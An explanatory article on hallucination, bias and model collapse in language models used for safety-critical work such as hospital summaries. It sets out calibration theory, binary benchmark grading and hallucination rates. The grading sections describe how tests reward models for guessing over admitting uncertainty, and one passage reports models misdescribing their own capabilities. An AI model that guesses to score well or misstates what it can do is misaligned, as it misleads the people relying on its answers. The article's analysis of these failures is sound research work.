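# Hallucination, bias and model collapse: what users of language models must check in safety-critical work

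## What hallucination, bias and model collapse are

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them for medical notes, legal research, engineering and fiction. Three of the best-studied failures of these models are hallucination, bias and model collapse. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Bias is a systematic difference in a model's outputs that the task does not justify, for example between patients who differ only in their sex. Model collapse is the degradation of successive models trained on the output of earlier ones, starting with the loss of rare cases.

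A user can catch a hallucination in a single answer if they have something to check it against. Bias appears only when someone compares many answers. Model collapse appears only across a succession of trained models, so a user cannot see it in any one answer.

### How a language model works

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It learns to do this in training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token a little more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and reward the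 kinds of answer that people rate highly.

After training, the parameters stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. When someone enters a question or a document (the prompt), the program computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers.

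A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Suppose a model has reached the word "Allergies" in a patient summary and gives "none" a probability of 0.70, "penicillin" 0.20 and "latex" 0.10. At a temperature of 1, the program uses these probabilities unchanged, and about one summary in five will list penicillin. At any other temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. In its July 2025 guidance page *Risks in large language models*, Norway's directorate of health (Helsedirektoratet) recommends low temperatures for medical use because they make answers more precise and consistent. Low temperatures do make answers more consistent, but if the wrong word has the highest probability, the program will choose it almost every time.

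Many systems also use retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Hospital software might fetch a patient's notes this way. Retrieval affects only that answer, unlike training, which changes the model's parameters and therefore every later answer.

### Hallucination: one answer

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes and suggest treatment. A man arrives with pneumonia, and the admitting doctor writes that he has no known allergies. The model's summary lists an allergy to penicillin. The doctor on the next shift reads only the summary and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic.

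This is an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the prompt or the supplied text, and anyone can find it by checking the notes. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world. If the model had supported its choice of antibiotic with a guideline that no medical body ever issued, the doctor could not detect the error from the patient's notes and would have to search for the guideline.

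Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, looked for errors of this sort. They had two 2023 OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, summarise the notes of 100 emergency patients discharged from a San Francisco hospital, and emergency doctors checked each summary against the original notes. GPT-4 ran at temperature 0 and was told to add nothing that was not in the note, but 42 of its 100 summaries still contained a hallucination. The most common kind, which occurred 15 times, arose partly because identifying details had been removed from the notes and the model filled the gaps with something plausible. But 11 times it invented outpatient appointments with specialists.

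Such figures depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. Williams and colleagues counted a false statement as a hallucination only if the correct information was missing from the notes. They counted it as an inaccuracy if the notes held the correct information and the summary got it wrong, and 10 of the GPT-4 summaries had an error of this kind. The penicillin allergy above is an inaccuracy by that rule. If the definition of hallucination included both kinds of error, the number of affected summaries would be between 42 and 52.

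Omission is a separate error. GPT-4 left clinically relevant information out of 47 summaries, most often findings from the physical examination. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, also distinguishes omissions from additions that the source text neither contains nor implies. A doctor who checks that every statement in a summary is true will not find what is missing from it.

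### Bias: many answers compared

In the invented hospital, a man and a woman come in with the same type of wrist fracture and report the same pain. The model suggests an opioid for him and paracetamol for her. Either suggestion might be acceptable on its own, so a doctor who sees one patient at a time has no reason to object.

This one pair does not prove bias either. If sampling produces the weaker suggestion in 30% of answers for everybody, two identical patients will get different suggestions 42% of the time by chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The hospital needs many such pairs before it can tell whether the model suggests the weaker drug more often for women than for men.

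Some differences in treatment are justified. Pregnancy rules out certain painkillers, and kidney disease can call for a lower dose, so a model that treated all patients alike would be worse. Even when a difference isn't justified, the comparison doesn't show which group was treated wrongly, since the women may have received too little or the men too much. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that a baseline is hard to set when the harm is a gap between groups. It therefore concentrates on cases in which people end up worse off than they would have been with no AI system.

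### Model collapse: a succession of models

After a year, the hospital retrains its model. By then the model has written most of the summaries on file, so the new version is trained largely on the old version's output. The hospital repeats this the following year. Unusual presentations, such as a heart attack without chest pain, were already rare in the doctors' own notes. They become rarer with each retraining until they disappear from the summaries.

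He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a loop of this kind in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. Working from 216,307 real radiology reports, they trained a model and had it write new reports. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the machine-written reports alone, and repeated this until they had four generations of models that had learned only from other models. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports the researchers sampled, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained.

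The same experiment shows why nobody would notice the damage from one report. The average length of the passage in which the radiologist interprets the image barely changed, from 39 words at the start to 34 at the end. But the spread fell from 33.6 words to 7.2, and 95% of the last generation's reports followed one narrow template. A 34-word report of pneumonia looks ordinary. The damage was in what thousands of reports, taken together, no longer mentioned.

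A doctor may notice that a summary leaves out a fracture, but one omission is no evidence that the model has lost the ability to report fractures, because models omit things for many reasons. Very advanced collapse is easier to spot. When He and colleagues repeated the loop on general clinical notes, the text became disconnected fragments, which any reader would question. By then the number of distinct medical terms had fallen from 656 to 222.

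These conditions were harsh because no human-written notes entered the training data after the first round. When the researchers mixed real data back in and filtered the machine-written text for quality, the text kept much more of its variety. In 2025, Helsedirektoratet described the risk as "not acute", though it could grow if large amounts of future training data are produced by models.

The false penicillin allergy can spread without any retraining. Once it is in the patient's record, retrieval may add it to the next prompt, and the next summary will repeat it. This is a copied error, not model collapse. Correcting the record stops it but does not fix a model already trained on thousands of bad summaries.

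### Mode collapse and homogenisation

Mode collapse means that one model gives a narrow range of outputs where many would be valid, such as setting nine out of ten bedtime stories in the same sort of village. Unlike model collapse, it does not require repeated training, so a model may show it from the day of its release. Researchers first described it in image generators. In language models it can result from post-training, which makes the answers that raters prefer more probable and other acceptable answers less probable.

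Homogenisation means that the outputs of many users or models become more alike. If forty hospitals use the same summariser, their discharge letters will start to resemble one another and contain similar mistakes. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model for important decisions and are therefore liable to fail in the same way at the same time.

Mode collapse, homogenisation and model collapse can contribute to one another, because narrow or uniform text makes poor training data for the next model. They still call for different checks. To check for mode collapse, a user can put the same request to one model a hundred times and compare the results. Checking for homogenisation requires comparing the work of different users or different models. Checking for model collapse requires earlier versions of the model and some account of what the developer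 trained it on.

### How NIST sorts these risks

The NIST framework's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) lists twelve risks. Hallucination is the second, under the name "confabulation". The sixth, "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", combines bias with overly uniform content because NIST considers the two to reinforce each other. Model collapse has no separate entry, but NIST mentions it under the sixth. NIST says that model collapse can occur when training relies too much on synthetic data, that overly uniform content can contribute to it, and that it may in turn make content more uniform.

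This grouping makes sense because all three problems could harm rare cases and minority groups, but it obscures a practical difference. A hospital can test a purchased model for bias on its own, using pairs of invented patients, but it needs information from the developer to judge the risk of collapse. A buyer who works down the twelve headings could easily fail to ask for that information. Use of the profile is voluntary. NIST's web page lists the parent framework, the *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023, as under revision, so the grouping may change.

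### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

NIST's choice of "confabulation" is part of a long-running argument about terms. Critics object that "hallucination" implies that software has a mind and perceptions that could go wrong. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has called the fashion for the word "appalling", because it makes plain errors sound like quirks. *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who run medical simulations, prefers "confabulation" as more accurate, although that word also comes from psychology, where it describes a person filling gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. It follows from their argument that fluent and confident wording is no sign of accuracy. They probably overstate the indifference,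 however. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude has internal circuits that make it decline questions by default and that switch off when it has enough information to answer. Hallucinations occurred when these circuits switched off wrongly.

When comparing studies, the scope of the word "hallucination" is a bigger problem than its connotations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls medical "hallucination" an umbrella term and divides it into seven categories, including unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Many other studies would not count either as hallucination.

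### Safety-critical use

A use is safety-critical if a wrong output can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or comparable harm before anyone corrects it. This depends on the consequences of an error, whatever the industry. A hospital kitchen's use of a model to list the allergens in each meal is safety-critical, but the press office's use of one to draft a parking notice is not, because an error would do little more than annoy people. Asking for the usual dose of a heart drug is safety-critical when a nurse is about to fill a syringe, but not when a novelist wants a character to mention the dose, even if both receive the same wrong answer.

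The definition also includes timing. Whether a wrong dose reaches the patient depends largely on how reliably the pharmacist catches it.

A count of errors does not show how serious they are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, note that the usual rates count a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally, though a clinician would act on them very differently. Estimates of how many errors are serious vary. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of model-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues, who judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. In the San Francisco study, a doctor rated every GPT-4 error for potential harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. That average comes from a single rater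 and from patients who were well enough to leave the emergency department. Even so, three of the errors had the potential for permanent harm. Two were omissions, one of which left out that staff had raised a stroke alert. The third was a hallucination, in which GPT-4 filled a gap in the notes by writing that a patient with a migraine had vertigo, probably from a stroke.

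## Why language models hallucinate

Much recent work on the causes of hallucination refers to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Its theory is that both stages of training contribute. Pretraining produces a model that makes some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training doesn't remove them, because most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

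"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, an open model. The researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The model had learned the format of a birthday but had no way to tell which date was right.

### Sorting true statements from false ones

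Kalai and colleagues connect hallucination to an older and better understood problem, why programs that sort items into two classes make mistakes. In their "Is-It-Valid" task, a program must label each statement valid or false. Half of the statements are true and appear in proportion to how often they occur in the source text, the whole body of writing from which the training examples come. The theory assumes that this text has no errors. The other half are plausible but false, and each is equally likely to appear.

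Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it gives every piece of text a probability. If a statement's probability is above a fixed threshold, the sorter labels it valid, and otherwise false. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the sorter's mistakes set a minimum for the model's own error rate:

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

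- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- mis is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the sorter labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible false ones.
- δ (delta) is the calibration term. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the share of the source text that those statements make up.

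Suppose the source text consists only of birthdays and mentions 1,000 people equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it treats all 365 dates as equally likely. Each statement about those 200 people then has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000. The sorter therefore labels them all false, including the 200 that are true. True statements make up half the task and the sorter gets a fifth of them wrong, so mis is 10%.

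In this example |V|/|E| is about 0.3%. The calibration term is zero, because the 800 learned statements receive 80% of the model's probability and make up 80% of the source text. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model picks a random date for one person in five and that date is nearly always wrong.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the task. False statements share half of the task equally, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model generates each false statement that it rates above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. True statements below the threshold also count for half as much in the task as in the source text. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the source text does. Little of that probability can go to true statements, because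 there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false statements.

By this proof, any system that learns to match the source text closely would hallucinate, whatever its architecture and whether or not it produces text one token at a time. The proof therefore doesn't support the common explanation that models hallucinate because they are "just autocomplete".

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

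The minimum matters only if δ is small. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and the same holds for her other forecasts. The theory needs much less calibration than this, because the model's total probability has to match the source text only for the group of statements above one threshold.

Pretraining pushes the model towards this match by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the text that actually occurs. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to statements that make up only 80% of the source text. Scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training can still improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that the magnitude of the loss's slope under this rescaling is exactly δ, so δ is zero when no small rescaling lowers the loss.

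Measurements mostly support this. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that it was well calibrated after pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports the same for nearly all the pretrained models it covers, including some with fewer than a billion parameters, as long as they answered directly. When the models reasoned step by step first, they were less well calibrated and tended to be underconfident.

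### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary. A model can learn them only by memorising them, so it can't learn any that are missing from its training examples.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing from the training data. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. For a language model, the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get about 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared, and the singleton rate indicates how common such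 people are. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once.

The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If ten training examples give Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. The predicted error rate also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the source text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people or rare diseases should expect more errors.

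For arbitrary facts, the full result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. The term containing N accounts for randomness in which facts the training examples include, and it is large unless N is very large. The table uses a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

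| Training examples (N) | Correction for chance | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | none |
| 100,000 | 33 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

For a small set of facts, such as the staff directory of one hospital, the theorem therefore guarantees no minimum error rate, but a model trained on such a set would not necessarily make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, which at one million examples gives an upper limit of about 21%. The true minimum therefore lies between 7.7% and 21%, a wide range because the proof uses conservative estimates.

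Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, starting from about zero. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved its hallucination rate. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, for which the correction for chance exceeds 100 points. Hallucination still fell as calibration got worse, so the pattern seems to hold well outside the range that the theorem covers.

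The singleton rate does not explain every false fact. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get facts wrong if they tend to appear more than once in its training data, such as references to books and articles, or if they are systematic, such as sums. Invented citations therefore need another explanation.

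### Errors with other causes

Some errors happen because the model is poorly suited to the task, even though the training text contains the necessary information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

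The same problem is starker in a trigram model, an older kind of model that predicts each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

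Kalai and colleagues list three further causes. A prompt may be unlike anything in the training text. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer the more familiar question of which material is denser. The training text may also contain errors, which the model reproduces. Finally, some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, are too hard to answer with any practical amount of computation. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes causes that arise while the model is answering, such as an ambiguous prompt or the random choice of tokens.

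Later experiments suggest that missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still choose Einstein because his name and relativity appear together so often in its training text. In one version of the test, with 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many of the errors remained even where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

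They found similar mistakes in everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 such questions, the four companies' models had error rates from 3.6% to 36%.

Hu and colleagues explain both results by saying that a common association outweighs the information in the prompt. They support this with a theorem that assumes the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence. They show that the singleton rate is a poor guide to errors of this kind, though they don't contradict the Is-It-Valid result, which holds whatever causes the sorter's mistakes. In the invented hospital, a model might list a penicillin allergy because "allergies" and "penicillin" so often occur together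 in medical writing, even though the notes in the prompt rule the allergy out, and more training text about allergies wouldn't necessarily help.

Researchers define hallucination differently, so it is hard to say what share of hallucinations these errors make up. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,499 errors on a test of following instructions and attributed 88.9% to faulty reasoning and 11.1% to wrong facts. They count any logical misstep as a hallucination. Someone who uses the word only for invented facts would find far fewer hallucinations in the same answers and would attribute a larger share of them to gaps in knowledge.

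### Why post-training leaves the problem in place

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They ask why a post-trained model still invents a person's birthday when it could say "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination to the tests by which developers mostly judge models, which use binary grading: one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. The paper's Observation 1 generalises this. Under binary grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score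 above zero.

Even with retrieval, a model that finds nothing useful still has a better expected score if it guesses than if it reports that the search failed.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software. The exception was WildBench, which scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. Some less prominent tests treat "I don't know" as the correct answer to certain questions, but they have little influence on how models rank.

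OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper, compares two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and shows how much binary grading can hide.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

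Observation 1 proves which strategy is best for a test-taker, but it doesn't measure how much leaderboards affect real models. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They influence models indirectly, because developers who want a high ranking train their models to score well.

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train many reasoning models. The model produces answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the training itself uses binary grading. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) cites earlier findings that such training worsens calibration and increases hallucination.

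Other forms of post-training also affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7%, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1%. Expected calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Putting questions in the chat format that ordinary users see added a further 2.7% to this error.

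The training method seems to affect how well a model is calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained to favour the answers that people preferred was significantly miscalibrated. The proposed reason is that pretraining and imitation reward a model for matching its probabilities to actual frequencies, while preference training does not.

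Developers could overlook this damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that they generally don't measure calibration, so a model can look better after each round of training while its confidence becomes less reliable.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. The test-maker chooses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

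This penalty makes t the break-even point. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. The expected score is therefore positive when q is greater than t and negative when it is less. A test-taker who wants the highest score should answer only when q, the chance of being right, is above t.

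| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at an 80% chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. By its own formula the penalty is 3, and a penalty of 2 would match a threshold of two thirds.)

At t = 0.5 the SimpleQA ranking reverses. For every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26 = −4 and o4-mini 24 − 75 = −51. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both, because even the more cautious model was right on fewer than half of the questions it tried. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither model had been told about the penalty.

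Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues suggest two changes to how AI researchers have applied the idea. One is to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, an ability they call behavioural calibration. The other is to add the penalty to the tests that already dominate the leaderboards. They argue that a separate hallucination test has little effect if abstaining lowers a model's score on all the others.

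Developers could also change the training rewards. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes sampling several answers to each question and adding a second reward alongside the one for correctness. A correct answer earns more if it agrees with the other samples, and an incorrect one earns more if it disagrees. The model should then give consistent answers when it is right and varied ones when it is wrong.

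A user can also put a confidence threshold in a prompt, but this only helps if the model's confidence is reliable. DeepSeek-V3 gave three false birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew. The threshold also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so a harmless slip in a patient summary counts as much as a stroke the patient never had.

The theory counts an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, so long answers are more likely to count as errors. A patient summary might contain 50 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 39% of such summaries will have at least one. Refusing to write the summary would not help the doctor, so abstaining has to mean leaving out the doubtful statements or marking them as uncertain. A summary that leaves them out may lack information the doctor needs.

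### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers and journalists have concluded that hallucination can't be eliminated. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli titled a 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate", which binary grading increases.

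Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. As a counterexample, they describe a system that combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator. This system never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up or compute and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

The 1,000 birthdays example shows how such a system avoids the minimum error rate. Suppose the model says "I don't know" for the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. It then makes no false statements. The sorter still mislabels the same 200 true statements, so mis is still 10%. But "I don't know" now takes up 20% of the model's probability and never occurs in the source text, which raises δ to 20%. The formula subtracts δ, so the minimum falls to zero. The model avoids errors by no longer matching the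 text it learned from, and post-training can change it in this way. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Vempala says that nothing prevents post-training, in principle, from reducing hallucination to zero.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine. A model can therefore avoid wrong answers, but only by declining some questions. Kalai and colleagues make the stronger case about what is possible, but their counterexample is a lookup table, which can't summarise a patient's notes or draft a contract. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose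 assistant could stay useful without ever hallucinating.

To decline at the right moments, a model must also estimate how likely it is to be right. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answer. In its example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. Even very small pretrained models are well calibrated, which fits this argument and suggests that much of the information needed for these estimates is already in the model before post-training.

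### Inside the network

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for that information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no known answer, and others came with a text that lacked the passage needed to answer them.

Just before a model produces the first token of its reply, it has a score for every possible token. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model favours answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

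When one answerable and one unanswerable question were chosen at random, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still zero or positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

To find out why, the researchers traced the margin to individual parts of each network. A network processes text in layers, each with many components that add to the scores or subtract from them. Typically, about 5% of the components had most of the influence. Those that favoured answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. Up to about 80% of the way through the network, the margin rose even when the model eventually abstained. The push towards abstaining came only after that and was often too weak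 to outweigh the earlier push towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the strength of these components to test whether they caused the behaviour. Moderately strengthening the ones that favour abstaining cut unjustified answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening did not eliminate unjustified answers. Making a model generally more hesitant is thus a poor remedy, because the model also declines more questions it could have answered.

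A small separate program that used the activity of these components correctly classified whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. This is good evidence that the models hold more information about what they can answer than their replies show.

Anthropic found that Claude, by contrast, declines to answer by default. The two studies used different models and methods, so both descriptions may be correct. In each case, a hallucination happens when the part of the network that should hold back an answer fails to do so. Neither study shows that binary grading caused this failure, although a model trained to guess could well develop it.

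The study by Nguyen and colleagues covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so it does not explain why a model gives the wrong dose of a drug when the right one is well documented. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital could try it on an open model it runs itself but not on a commercial assistant it uses over the internet.

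## How often current models hallucinate

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and two very different comparisons of its hallucination rate with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, circulated. One showed a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%, and the other showed a fall from 92% to 51%. Both can be right because the tests measured different behaviour and used different denominators.

The lower pair of figures comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. OpenAI lists them in a table as results of an "internal hallucination benchmark" but doesn't say what they are percentages of. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. Since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2, the figures probably come from that evaluation. If so, they show how often a model claims, for example, that it can open a file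 when it can't, and they don't show how often it gets a drug dose wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) nevertheless presented them simply as Astra's hallucination rate.

The higher pair comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The test is closed-book, so the model answers from memory, without documents or search. When Artificial Analysis introduced it in 2025, it defined the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Astra's 51% therefore means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time and mostly declined the rest of the time. It doesn't mean that half of all its answers were false. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined.

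The headline scores do not show this change. Both models score 61 on Artificial Analysis' overall index (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

### One set of answers, three rates

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard, the model got 60.1% right and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

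| Wrong answers as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| all questions | 27% |
| questions the model answered | 31% |
| questions the model did not get right | 68% |

The first rate predicts how many errors a batch of questions will produce. The second is the chance that a given answer is wrong, which is what someone reading that answer needs to know. The third, which Artificial Analysis uses, shows how the model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer.

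The third rate can be high for a model that makes few mistakes. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and declines 2, while another gets 20 right and 30 wrong, and declines 50. The first has a rate of 80% (8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right) and the second 37.5% (30 of 80), although the second made almost four times as many errors.

### Questions answered from memory

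The newest closed-book figures are from November 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives these rates for version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
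| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |

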